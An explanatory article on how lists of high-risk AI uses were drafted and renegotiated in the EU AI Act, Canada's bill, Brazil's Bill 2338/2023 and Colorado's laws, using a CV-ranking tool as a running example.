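# How lists of high-risk AI uses change as laws are negotiated: the European Union, Canada, Brazil and the US states

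## What a high-risk list decides

A high-risk list is the part of an artificial intelligence law that names the uses of AI subject to the law's heaviest duties short of a ban. Most such lists include hiring, lending, education and access to public benefits, and some include policing and border control. The best-known list is in the European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024. Canada's government proposed a similar class, called "high-impact", in 2022, but the bill died in January 2025 before either house of Parliament had passed it. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with a list in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Colorado enacted a broad law of this kind in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before the original had applied. In all four places the list changed between the first draft and the latest one. Legislators sometimes added or removed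 an entry, and sometimes changed a definition elsewhere in the text so that the same entry covered more or fewer systems.

### Classes first, duties second

Legislators writing this type of law sort AI systems into classes by the harm they might do, then attach duties to each class as a whole. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the EU's four levels: banned practices (nine, including social scoring), high-risk systems, limited-risk systems (mostly subject to disclosure duties), and the rest. A diagram in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note for its members, labels this last group "not regulated".

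Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads CVs and a job description, the tool scores and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads the ranking and decides whom to interview. If the tool belongs to the EU's high-risk class, the company must run a risk-management process, train and test the tool on data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, keep a quality management system, build the tool so that a person can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. The employer must follow the instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants about the tool. If the tool falls outside the class, nearly all of these duties disappear. The general duty that remains is for everyone who supplies or uses AI professionally to support the AI literacy of their staff. Since July 2026, that duty has included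 a provision that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy; the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation.

So a few words in a list can decide whether a business needs a full compliance programme or has almost nothing to do. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note to clients, classification determines the compliance burden, the cost of deployment and, in some cases, whether a business can use the system at all.

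The AI Act calls the software company in the example a provider and the employer a deployer. *Definitions*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms and network regulator, reprints the Act's definitions of both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. Colorado's law makes the same distinction but calls the provider a developer.

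An impact assessment is a documented study, made before or during a system's use, of the harm the system may do and how the organisation will reduce it. The term causes confusion because an assessment can serve two purposes. It can be a duty that applies once a system is classed as high-risk. The AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and Colorado's 2024 law would have required an assessment every year. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the 2026 replacement dropped this requirement. An assessment can also be used to decide whether a system is high-risk in the first place.

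### Four ways of drawing the line

A legislature can list uses or sectors as high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act groups its entries under eight areas, and one entry covers AI intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (Future of Life Institute, *Annex III*).

A high-risk list can name types of decision without specifying the tasks AI performs in them. Colorado's 2026 law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for or compensation related to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

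A law can leave the list to a regulator or to the government of the day. Canada's bill, as introduced in June 2022, defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations that nobody had yet written, so a vendor of the ranking tool could not have told from the bill whether the tool was high-impact.

A government can instead have each organisation assess the impact of its own system. Canadian federal departments have worked this way since a 2019 directive on automated decisions. The department answers a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four levels, which determines the department's duties.

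Most laws combine these approaches. In the AI Act, legislators named the uses, gave the Commission power to amend the list later, and let a provider argue on its own assessment that a listed system is harmless. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), put out for comment in May, treat the list of uses in Annex III as exhaustive, so adding a use requires a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts under powers the law gives it. Colorado's legislators named the decisions and then told the state's attorney general to write rules. A reader who compares only the headings of two drafts will therefore miss a transfer of power from the legislature to a regulator, or from a regulator to the companies.

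### Where the ranking tool's status can turn

Under both the European and the Colorado law, the status of the ranking tool depends on the heading it falls under, the verb that connects the tool to the decision, the exceptions, the person who does the classifying and the date on which the duties start. (A prior question, whether the software counts as AI at all, comes first in the checklist on the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page. For a tool that learns from past hiring data the answer is easy.)

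Both laws have an employment heading, but the EU's covers self-employment and Colorado's probably does not. Annex III includes "access to self-employment", and the European Commission gives as a high-risk example an online platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers only work that creates or may create "an employer-employee relationship", and the employment law firm Littler, in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, reads this as excluding decisions about independent contractors. The EU classification also depends on how a tool is used. The Commission places a tool outside the list if jobseekers use it to rank vacancies for themselves and only they see the results, but inside if an employment agency uses it to match candidates with vacancies for its caseworkers, even though the software might be nearly identical.

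Whether a tool is high-risk depends as much on the law's verb as on the heading the tool falls under. Annex III mostly covers systems "intended to be used" for a listed purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone uses it. In the Commission's reading, a human check does not change the class, because a recruiter who looks over a ranking does not alter what the ranking is for. Colorado's test is whether the tool "materially influences" the decision, which depends on how much the output counts in practice. Suppose one employer interviews only the top ten names, while another has recruiters read every CV, choose, and glance at the ranking afterwards. Both have bought a high-risk system under the EU's list, but the second employer has a fair argument that Colorado's law does not cover its use.

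Exceptions narrow both laws further. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Commission's draft would exempt a tool that merely extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The ranking tool remains high-risk, and a vendor cannot avoid this by splitting it into small modules that each look harmless, because the Commission assesses the combined system. Colorado's legislators reached a similar result in a different way. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, from the law firm Constangy, concludes that a tool that only organises application materials may fall outside the law, whereas one that scores or ranks applicants and affects who advances is more likely to be covered.

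In the EU, the provider, not an authority, decides whether the tool is high-risk before it goes on sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk must document its reasoning before the system reaches the market, register the system and give the reasoning to a national authority on request. These duties are lighter than those for high-risk systems, but they leave records for regulators to check. The Commission's guidelines help the provider decide but are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in their opening chapters that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. An employer that repurposes a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. In Colorado, companies also classify their own tools without an authority doing so before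 sale, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out that a developer is responsible only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to by contract.

A high-risk list's effect also depends on when its duties start. The EU's duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, after a 2026 amendment moved them back from August 2026, and its duties for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I start on 2 August 2028. Colorado's start on 1 January 2027. In December 2026, a vendor selling the ranking tool in Munich and Denver therefore has no high-risk duties under either law, although both lists have been enacted and both appear to cover the tool. Discrimination and data-protection law still apply. The EU's Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly, so each postponement increases the number of older tools outside the rules.

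### Who can change a list, and when

In the EU the Commission writes the first draft. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, and the directly elected European Parliament can then rewrite it. The Council usually sets out its position in a text called a general approach. In Parliament a rapporteur, the member responsible for the file, drafts amendments, which go through committee to a vote of the whole house. Negotiators from the Council and Parliament then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in talks called trilogues, and agree a single text that both institutions must approve. Outsiders have the most trouble seeing who asked for what at this stage, and the talks can change a law's reach without changing the list. In 2026 the Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of supporting measures, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital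 Omnibus on AI* (2026), the trilogue compromise set fixed dates instead. Once the law is in force, the Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act, within conditions set by the Act, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

A Canadian government bill normally starts in the House of Commons. Members vote on its principle at second reading, and a committee then hears witnesses and amends the text clause by clause, which is the best opportunity to change a list. After a final Commons vote, the Senate repeats the process, and the Commons must agree to any Senate changes. Unfinished bills die if the government ends the parliamentary session or an election is called. Where an Act leaves the details to regulations, the cabinet can write the list after the Act passes, and later change it, without another vote in Parliament.

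Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so the Chamber of Deputies is the revising house. In each house, a rapporteur can propose a complete substitute text, so a list may change completely from one report to the next. If the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject the Chamber's changes but cannot rewrite the bill. The president may then veto all or part of it. A partial veto must remove a whole article, paragraph or numbered item. Since Brazilian drafters usually number the entries in a list, a president could veto a single high-risk use and sign the rest. Congress can override the veto by an absolute majority in each house.

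US states vary, but Colorado's procedure is typical. A bill goes to committee, then to second reading, where the whole chamber can amend it, then to a recorded vote at third reading. The other chamber repeats these steps, and both must pass the same text. The governor can veto individual spending items but otherwise signs or vetoes the whole bill. Virginia's governor can also send a bill back with proposed amendments. Colorado's session lasts 120 days, and Texas holds a regular session only every other year, so time can easily run out before legislators settle a dispute over one definition.

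Much of the drafting can also happen before a bill's first reading or after its last. Colorado's governor set up a working group in October 2025. The group published a proposal the following March and, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the legislature adopted it almost word for word. The legislators also suggested that the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by rule, with presumptions and examples. Draft rules appeared in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected that the presumption about when a tool has material influence went further than the statute, and urged the state to narrow it. For an employer using the ranking tool, that presumption could matter more than anything in the list of decisions.

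## The European Commission's first list, 2020 to 2021

### A risky sector and a risky use

The EU's list began as a two-part test in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published for comment in February 2020. An AI application would be high-risk only if it operated in a risky sector and its use there was likely to create significant risks. The law would name every risky sector, and the Commission gave health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. The Commission suggested judging a use by its effect on people: whether it changed their legal position or did something comparably serious, whether it could injure or kill them or cause significant damage, and whether they could reasonably avoid the effect. It gave the example of a hospital's appointment scheduler, which operates in a risky sector but whose faults would not normally do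 enough harm to justify legislation.

The Commission's examples included public employment services but not private hiring, so the test would probably have missed a CV-ranking tool at an ordinary company. The Commission therefore made an exception for AI used in recruitment or in ways that affect workers' rights, which would be high-risk in any sector. It made the same exception for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by features such as their faces) and other intrusive surveillance technology.

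The consultation ran until 14 June 2020. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a study of the proposed law, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk applications and 30.6% doubted that limit. Small and medium-sized firms favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. On remote biometric identification in public places, 28% wanted a general ban and another 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it. Only 6.2% thought that no further rules were necessary. Respondents also disagreed about the definition of AI, which determines what any list can cover. At least 11% of large companies found the Commission's definition too broad, and civil society organisations tended to find it too narrow.

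In its written response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government accepted that the two-part test was clear but warned that its simplicity might cause problems for complex uses. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021), part of the Open Society Foundations, objected to the whole plan in a response filed in June 2020, arguing that a law confined to "high risk" scenarios was too narrow to safeguard human rights and counter discrimination.

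### Parliament's annex

The European Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law and attach a draft of its own. It did so on 20 October 2020, when it adopted resolution 2020/2012(INL) by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020). The rapporteur, the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco, wrote the Legal Affairs Committee's text (European Parliament, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects*, 2020).

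Parliament kept the Commission's combination of sector and use but listed the sectors and uses. In committee, Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish liberal, had asked for an annex with an exhaustive list that the Commission would review (Parltrack, *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*). García del Blanco proposed a list that was "exhaustive and cumulative", meaning that a system had to match both a listed sector and a listed use to count as high-risk (quoted in Agence Europe, *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high risk artificial intelligence systems*).

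The sectors on Parliament's list were employment, education, health care, transport, energy, the public sector, defence and security, and finance, banking and insurance. Because the list included employment, Parliament did not need the White Paper's special exception for hiring. The uses included recruitment, student grading, loans, election campaigns, automated driving and autonomous military systems.

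Agence Europe, reporting on the committee stage, described the annex as a compromise that had added finance and insurance to the sectors and removed the environment. Waste management and emissions control stayed among the uses, but under a cumulative test, which required both a listed sector and a listed use, they could now count as high-risk only within one of the remaining sectors, such as energy.

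### Twenty-one uses in eight areas

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the bill published on 21 April 2021, had no sector test. In the impact assessment, the Commission explained that broad sectors were of little help in identifying risky uses. Document management in the courts, for example, is a low-risk use in a high-risk sector, and high-risk uses also occur in low-risk sectors.

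Under the bill, an AI system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be part of a product, such as machinery or a medical device, that already needed an outside safety check under EU law. (The list of those laws was Annex II at the time and is now Annex I.) Or it could have one of the 21 uses listed under eight headings in Annex III. A system with a listed use was automatically high-risk, because the bill had no exception like the later Article 6(3).

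| Area in the April 2021 Annex III | Uses | What the entries covered | Nearest use in Parliament's 2020 annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | 1 | Remote biometric identification, live or from recordings | None in the annex |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components for road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | Traffic management; energy production and distribution |
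| Education and vocational training | 2 | Admission or assignment to institutions; assessment of students and of candidates in admission tests | Grading and assessment of students |
| Employment, management of workers, access to self-employment | 2 | Recruitment and selection; promotion, termination, task allocation and monitoring | Recruitment |
| Essential private and public services and benefits | 3 | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; dispatch of emergency services | Allocation of public funds; granting loans |
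| Law enforcement | 7 | Individual risk assessment; lie and emotion detection; deepfake detection; reliability of evidence; crime prediction by profiling; profiling in investigations; crime analytics | Public-sector decisions with a significant effect on rights |
| Migration, asylum and border control | 4 | Lie and emotion detection; risk assessment of people entering; checks on travel documents; examination of asylum, visa and residence applications | As above |
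| Justice and democratic processes | 1 | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case | As above |

The list now clearly covered the ranking tool, because its recruitment entry included "screening or filtering applications". It also covered credit scoring, except for systems that small providers built for their own use.

Police and border authorities accounted for 11 of the 21 uses, partly because the Commission rejected calls for bans. More than 60 non-governmental organisations had asked for outright bans on several practices, including predictive policing, individual risk assessment in criminal law, and AI in border control and in allocating social security benefits. The Commission replied in the impact assessment that transparency, accuracy and human oversight could deal with the problems, and that regulated AI might help authorities use scarce resources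 better. The practices the organisations wanted banned therefore became high-risk uses, which a police force or benefits office could continue if the provider met the requirements.

The Commission left out most of the other uses on Parliament's list and gave its reasons for each. It said that existing rules already governed algorithmic trading in detail, that military AI belonged to the EU's foreign and security policy, and that other pending bills covered elections and political campaigns. It found existing law sufficient and the evidence of harm too weak for brokering, taxation and emissions control, but did not rule out adding them later. It put medical devices and vehicles in the part of the bill that dealt with products. The new requirements would apply to cars only once the EU wrote them into vehicle legislation.

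### Why a closed list

The Commission compared five options for the law as a whole. A voluntary label would have reached only the companies that applied for it. Separate laws for each problem would have come late and might have contradicted one another. The Commission estimated that requirements for all AI would cost about €3 billion in 2025, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for verification. It estimated that a law limited to high-risk systems would cost €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for verification. It preferred the remaining option, which combined this narrower law with voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI.

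The Commission also considered writing general criteria into the law and having each provider judge whether its own system was high-risk. It acknowledged that this would be more dynamic and might catch dangerous uses that its own list had missed. It rejected the idea because companies would face considerable legal uncertainty and higher costs in working out whether the rules applied to them. A vendor of the ranking tool can look up recruitment in Annex III, whereas under general criteria it would have to assess how severe and how reversible the harm might be, then defend its answer to a regulator. With a closed list, however, a harmful use that nobody has thought of stays outside the list until someone changes the annex.

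A closed list also suited the Commission's aim of a single market. The Commission expected that systems outside the list would in principle be protected from diverging national rules, so the list would determine both which companies had duties and where member states could no longer legislate.

To draw up the list, Commission staff began with 132 AI uses from a draft report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. They added others from Parliament's report, the consultation and their own research. They then applied ten criteria:

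- how widely the system is or will be in use
- whether it has already caused harm or serious concern
- how bad the harm would be
- how many people it could reach
- whether it could cause more than one kind of harm
- how far people depend on the result and can opt out
- how vulnerable they are in relation to the user
- whether anyone can reverse the outcome
- what legal remedies exist
- how far existing EU law already prevents the risk

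The staff acknowledged that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so much of the screening relied on judgement about what might go wrong. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gave a positive opinion at the second attempt in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*.

### What the Commission could add later

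Article 7 of the bill gave the Commission a delegated power to add a use to Annex III if it fell within one of the eight areas and posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Commission would judge the risk by eight criteria, mostly condensed from the ten used in the screening. The new list of criteria left out whether a system could cause several kinds of harm, merged others, and added the system's intended purpose. The article did not allow the Commission to remove uses.

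In 2020 sectors had helped to decide whether a use was risky, and in 2021 they limited how far the Commission could extend the list alone. The wording of the headings therefore mattered even where the list had no matching entry. The first area's heading mentioned biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by bodily features), but its only entry was identification. The last area's heading mentioned democratic processes, but its only entry concerned courts. The Commission could have added uses of either kind by delegated act if they were risky enough. Taxation and emissions control, which the Commission had said it might add later, are hard to place under any of the eight headings, so adding them would probably have needed an amendment passed by Parliament and the Council.

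### How many systems, and at what cost

The Commission took its cost figures from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report by outside contractors. For a provider that already followed standard business practice, the maximum cost per system was €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation and traceability, and €3,627 for information to users, or nearly €10,800 in all. The Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It called that 4% to 5% of an average development cost of €170,000, although the division gives about 3.5% to 4%. Other costs applied in some cases:

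- €10,733 for a provider that did not already check robustness and accuracy
- €3,000 to €7,500 where an outside body had to review the system's documentation
- €5,000 to €8,000 a year in staff time for a user that had to oversee the system

The estimate for the whole economy also depended on the assumption that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The Commission justified this range only by saying that the high-risk class was meant for exceptional circumstances, and it noted that the legislators had not yet settled the list. The support study had assumed 10%. Axel Voss (2022), a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, quoted the study's statement that "the actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on the definition of high-risk systems. If the true share were 30%, the Commission's estimate would at least double, even if the cost per system stayed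 the same.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), a think-tank paper published that July, called the list of high-risk uses long and predicted a high cost. Its author, Ben Mueller, said the central question in the debate was what fraction of AI systems legislators would class as high-risk, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He also put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The estimate was this high because it included a quality management system, the internal procedures that the bill required of high-risk providers. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had one and that counting it would be "misleading".

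CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the support study, disputed the €400,000 figure (CEPS 2021). It estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and that only a company starting from nothing would pay the full amount. (The upper figure plus one year's maintenance comes to about €400,000.) The gap between €7,000 and €400,000 came mainly from different assumptions about the company. The Commission's assumption that a company already has a quality management system is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, which needs one to sell its products. It is much less reasonable for a start-up whose first product is a hiring tool, and Annex III brought such companies into scope.

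Under the Commission's bill, providers of nearly all Annex III systems would assess their own systems. Only remote biometric identification needed an outside assessment, and a provider could avoid this by following harmonised technical standards. *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued that outside assessment should be the rule for every high-risk system, with self-assessment kept for systems that were not high-risk.

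## How the Council and Parliament rewrote the list, 2021 to 2023

The Council and the European Parliament each rewrote the Commission's list of 21 high-risk uses before negotiating with each other. The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Both kept the eight areas of Annex III but changed the entries within them, leaving 19 uses in the Council's version and 27 in Parliament's. Each also added a clause outside the annex under which some listed systems would not count as high-risk.

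### The three texts side by side

The Council's entries in the table come from the annex to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note presenting the general approach to ministers. Parliament's entries come from the amendments that the European Parliament (2024) published in the EU's Official Journal beside the Commission's wording.

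| Use | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Remote, live or from recordings | Remote | All identification that the Act does not ban, except checks that people are who they claim to be |
| Inferring personal traits from biometric data | Not listed | Not listed | Added, including emotion recognition where not banned |
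| Safety components of infrastructure | Road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity | Adds critical digital infrastructure | Adds critical digital infrastructure, and rail and air traffic unless other EU law covers them; split into two entries |
| Admission to education | Listed | Kept, for all levels | Adds systems that materially influence admission |
| Assessing students | Listed | Reworded as evaluating learning outcomes | Kept |
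| Deciding what level of education suits a person | Not listed | Not listed | Added |
| Detecting cheating in tests | Not listed | Not listed | Added |
| Recruitment | Job adverts, screening, evaluation | Adverts only if targeted | Adverts only if targeted |
| Managing workers | Promotion, termination, task allocation, monitoring | Task allocation only if based on behaviour or personal traits | Same limit on task allocation; adds systems that materially influence decisions |
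| Public benefits | Listed | Limited to "essential" benefits and services | Adds health care, housing, energy and internet |
| Credit scoring | Except small providers' own use | Except micro and small firms' own use | No exception for small firms; excludes fraud detection |
| Life and health insurance | Not listed | Risk assessment and pricing, except micro and small firms' own use | Decisions on eligibility |
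| Emergency services | Dispatch | Kept | Adds classifying calls, dispatching police and triage of patients |
| Police: risk that a person will offend or become a victim | Listed | Kept | Deleted |
| Police: lie and emotion detection | Listed | Kept | Lie detection only |
| Police: deepfake detection | Listed | Deleted | Deleted |
| Police: reliability of evidence | Listed | Kept | Kept |
| Police: predicting crime by profiling | Listed | Kept | Deleted |
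| Police: profiling in investigations | Listed | Kept | Kept |
| Police: crime analytics | Listed | Deleted | Kept |
| Borders: lie and emotion detection | Listed | Kept | Lie detection only |
| Borders: risk posed by people entering | Listed | Kept | Kept |
| Borders: checking travel documents | Listed | Deleted | Kept |
| Asylum, visa and residence applications | Listed | Kept | Adds judging whether evidence is true |
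| Borders: surveillance to detect or identify people | Not listed | Not listed | Added |
| Borders: forecasting migration | Not listed | Not listed | Added |
| Courts | Helping judges research, interpret and apply the law | Drops research | Adds administrative bodies and alternative dispute resolution |
| Influencing elections and referendums | Not listed | Not listed | Added |
| Recommender systems of very large social media platforms | Not listed | Not listed | Added |
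| **Total entries** | **21** | **19** | **27** |

The Council and Parliament agreed on more than the totals suggest. Both added digital infrastructure and some uses in life and health insurance, and both removed deepfake detection by police. They differed most over the 11 entries on police and border authorities, which became eight in the Council's list and ten in Parliament's.

Deleting a use from the list could also either loosen or tighten the rules on it. The Council deleted crime analytics, which would have let a police force buy such software without its provider having to meet the high-risk requirements. Parliament deleted crime prediction by profiling because it wanted to ban the practice.

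### What the Council took out and put in

Member states take six-month turns chairing the Council, and successive chairs drafted its text. Portugal opened the talks in spring 2021. Seventeen governments submitted written comments that November, and staff compiled them in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Slovenia drafted a first compromise on the opening articles and the first three annexes, France finished a complete text in June 2022, and the Czech Republic revised it several times to produce the final version.

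The note to ministers records the three deletions without giving a reason or naming a government that asked for them. Two have an obvious rationale, since deepfake detectors and passport scanners check whether a file or document is genuine, which might seem less intrusive than assessing a person. The deletion of crime analytics is harder to explain this way, because the Commission's entry covered systems that search large data sets about people for "hidden relationships". However, the Council extended the remaining police and border entries to systems that others use on the authorities' behalf, so a police force could not avoid them by hiring a contractor.

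Parliament's 2020 draft listed insurance as a risky sector, but the Commission left it out of its bill. In the Council, governments argued over how much of the industry to cover. *Compromise proposal on the EU's legal framework for artificial intelligence*, from the German insurers' association GDV, objected to treating all the industry's uses of AI as high-risk. In a late change, the governments limited the entry to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance and left the rest to existing insurance law, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The result is close to what the insurers wanted, but neither source shows that their objection produced it. Under the Council's text, an insurer that used AI to price car or home policies would have had no high-risk duties for that use.

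The Council also let the Commission remove uses by delegated act, not only add them, with conditions on removals to protect fundamental rights. The note does not name a sponsor for this change either.

Changes to the definition of AI, at the front of the bill, affected every entry at once. The Commission's definition had covered machine learning, logic-based systems and a third group that included statistical approaches. The Council kept only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. A bank whose credit scorecard rested on a conventional statistical formula might therefore have escaped the law, although credit scoring stayed on the list. (Parliament also deleted the Commission's list of techniques, and wrote that the definition should distinguish AI from "simpler software systems".)

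### "Purely accessory" outputs

The Council's most far-reaching change, in Article 6(3), was to stop treating every system with a listed use as high-risk. Classification would also depend on how much the system's output mattered to the decision, and a system whose output was "purely accessory" could fall outside the class. The Council said it wanted to leave out systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks.

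The Czech presidency developed the test in the summer and autumn of 2022, after a debate on policy options in July. An earlier version treated a system as high-risk if its output took effect without human validation, or if the output was the sole basis for a decision or more than accessory to it. The presidency later removed the reference to human validation. The note to ministers does not identify who first asked for the test. Estonia, its most detailed critic on record, sent written objections in October 2022, which the Council circulated as Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*.

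Estonia agreed that the list needed limits so that, for example, software that corrects the grammar of a university's acceptance letters would not count as a system that determines access to education. But it feared that the test would exclude systems that advise a human decision-maker, which in its view had caused some of the worst fundamental rights problems so far. It also thought the words "purely accessory" were too vague, and cited four years of experience with the EU's data protection law, where ambiguity about scope had weakened compliance and enforcement.

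Estonia's most practical objection was that a provider would have to classify its system without knowing how customers would use it. For example, the vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants could require recruiters by contract to treat the ranking as a minor aid, then claim that the output was accessory, even if every customer interviewed only the top ten names. Estonia asked instead for an explicit list of exempt uses, perhaps in a separate annex that the Commission could update.

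The presidency kept the test but left the detail to implementing acts, measures that the Commission would adopt under the member states' control. In the next version, the presidency rewrote the sentence about those acts to clarify their purpose, according to its note in the Council of the EU's files. Estonia had proposed new wording for the same passage, although the note does not mention Estonia. A week before ministers met, BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, particularly praised the Council's definition of AI and its high-risk classification, but remained "gravely troubled" by the law's overall direction.

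### Parliament's longer list

In Parliament, two committees shared the file, and each appointed a co-rapporteur: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Several of the final changes came from their draft report, which the European Parliament published in April 2022. They proposed adding entries on eligibility for life and health insurance and on influencing voters, and extending the emergency services entry to cover call handling and patient triage. They also proposed deleting the two police entries on individual risk assessment and crime prediction. They justified this in one line, saying that predictive policing had moved to the article on banned practices, and did not mention that one of the entries also covered estimating who might become a victim of crime.

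The co-rapporteurs' draft listed systems that count ballots and AI that significantly affects children's development, but the text that Parliament adopted includes neither. In 2022 the voter entry covered systems used by or for parties, candidates and public authorities. By June 2023 it had been broadened to any system intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, except tools that voters never encounter, such as software for organising a campaign's logistics.

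The draft had no entry for recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts a user sees. One had been added by May 2023, when the two committees voted. A European Parliament press release from that month credits the addition to members generally, and neither it nor the published amendments name a sponsor. The entry covered only social media platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU that are designated as very large under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It applied only to recommendations of content posted by users, so it excluded an online shop's product suggestions.

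The new biometric and border entries were not in the 2022 draft either, and the adopted text does not show who asked for them. Parliament's bans partly shaped these entries. Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border authorities, in workplaces and in education, which is why emotion detection was removed from the police and border entries and a general entry on emotion recognition was added to the biometric area. Party groups bargained over the bans. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a proposal to ban AI for general monitoring of private communications was dropped because the centre-right European People's Party opposed it, and in return the party accepted a wider ban on biometric identification.

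European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wanted more border uses banned. In EUobserver's *MEPs push for world's toughest rules on AI*, EDRi criticised MEPs for not banning AI lie detectors and discriminatory risk profiling of migrants. Parliament kept both as high-risk uses. Tudorache replied that a border crossing is a public space, so the ban on live facial recognition in public would apply there.

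Parliament also reworded the entries on school admissions, managing workers and insurance to cover systems that "materially influence" a decision as well as those that make it. Colorado's 2026 law uses the same phrase. The Council's accessory test did the opposite, treating a smaller role in the decision as a reason to leave a system out.

### "Significant risk" and the duty to notify

Parliament nevertheless added its own exemption. Its new opening sentence to Annex III made listed uses high-risk only if they met the criteria in Article 6, which required a significant risk of harm. The Jakarta Post's *EU lawmakers take first step toward AI curbs* (2023) described this as an extra threshold that could reduce the number of systems covered. EDRi warned that weakening the high-risk definition in any way would create dangerous loopholes.

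The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament* observed that the Council's clause and Parliament's had the same purpose. But Parliament based its test on harm and added a check on the provider's assessment. A provider that thought its listed system posed no significant risk would have to notify the national supervisory authority or the new EU AI Office, which would have three months to object. A provider that put a wrongly classified system on sale before the three months were up would face penalties.

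The two clauses would probably have produced different results for the ranking tool. A vendor could reasonably have argued under the Council's clause that recruiters only consult the ranking. It would have had more trouble persuading an authority under Parliament's clause that ranking applicants posed no significant risk to fundamental rights, because the ranking could be discriminatory. Neither the adopted text nor Bird & Bird's account identifies who asked for Parliament's condition.

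### Text generators on the list

Parliament's negotiators also spent over a year on a ninth area for Annex III, "Other applications", which never reached the adopted text. The April 2022 draft report proposed that it cover systems that generate complex text, such as news articles or novels, that people would mistake for human work, and systems that produce convincing fake audio or video of real people. The draft came seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Japan Times (2023) reported that generative AI did not feature prominently in EU lawmakers' plans as late as February 2023, but that describes the Commission's bill better than Parliament's draft.

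Benifei, Tudorache and their colleagues then proposed separate amendments with different exceptions. Tudorache's group exempted systems used only for content that a human reviewed and for which a person or company in the EU was legally or editorially responsible. Benifei's group exempted content in evidently artistic or fictional works. In early 2023 the co-rapporteurs put the idea into a compromise, and IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, described it in *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act* as a new category for generative AI systems like ChatGPT.

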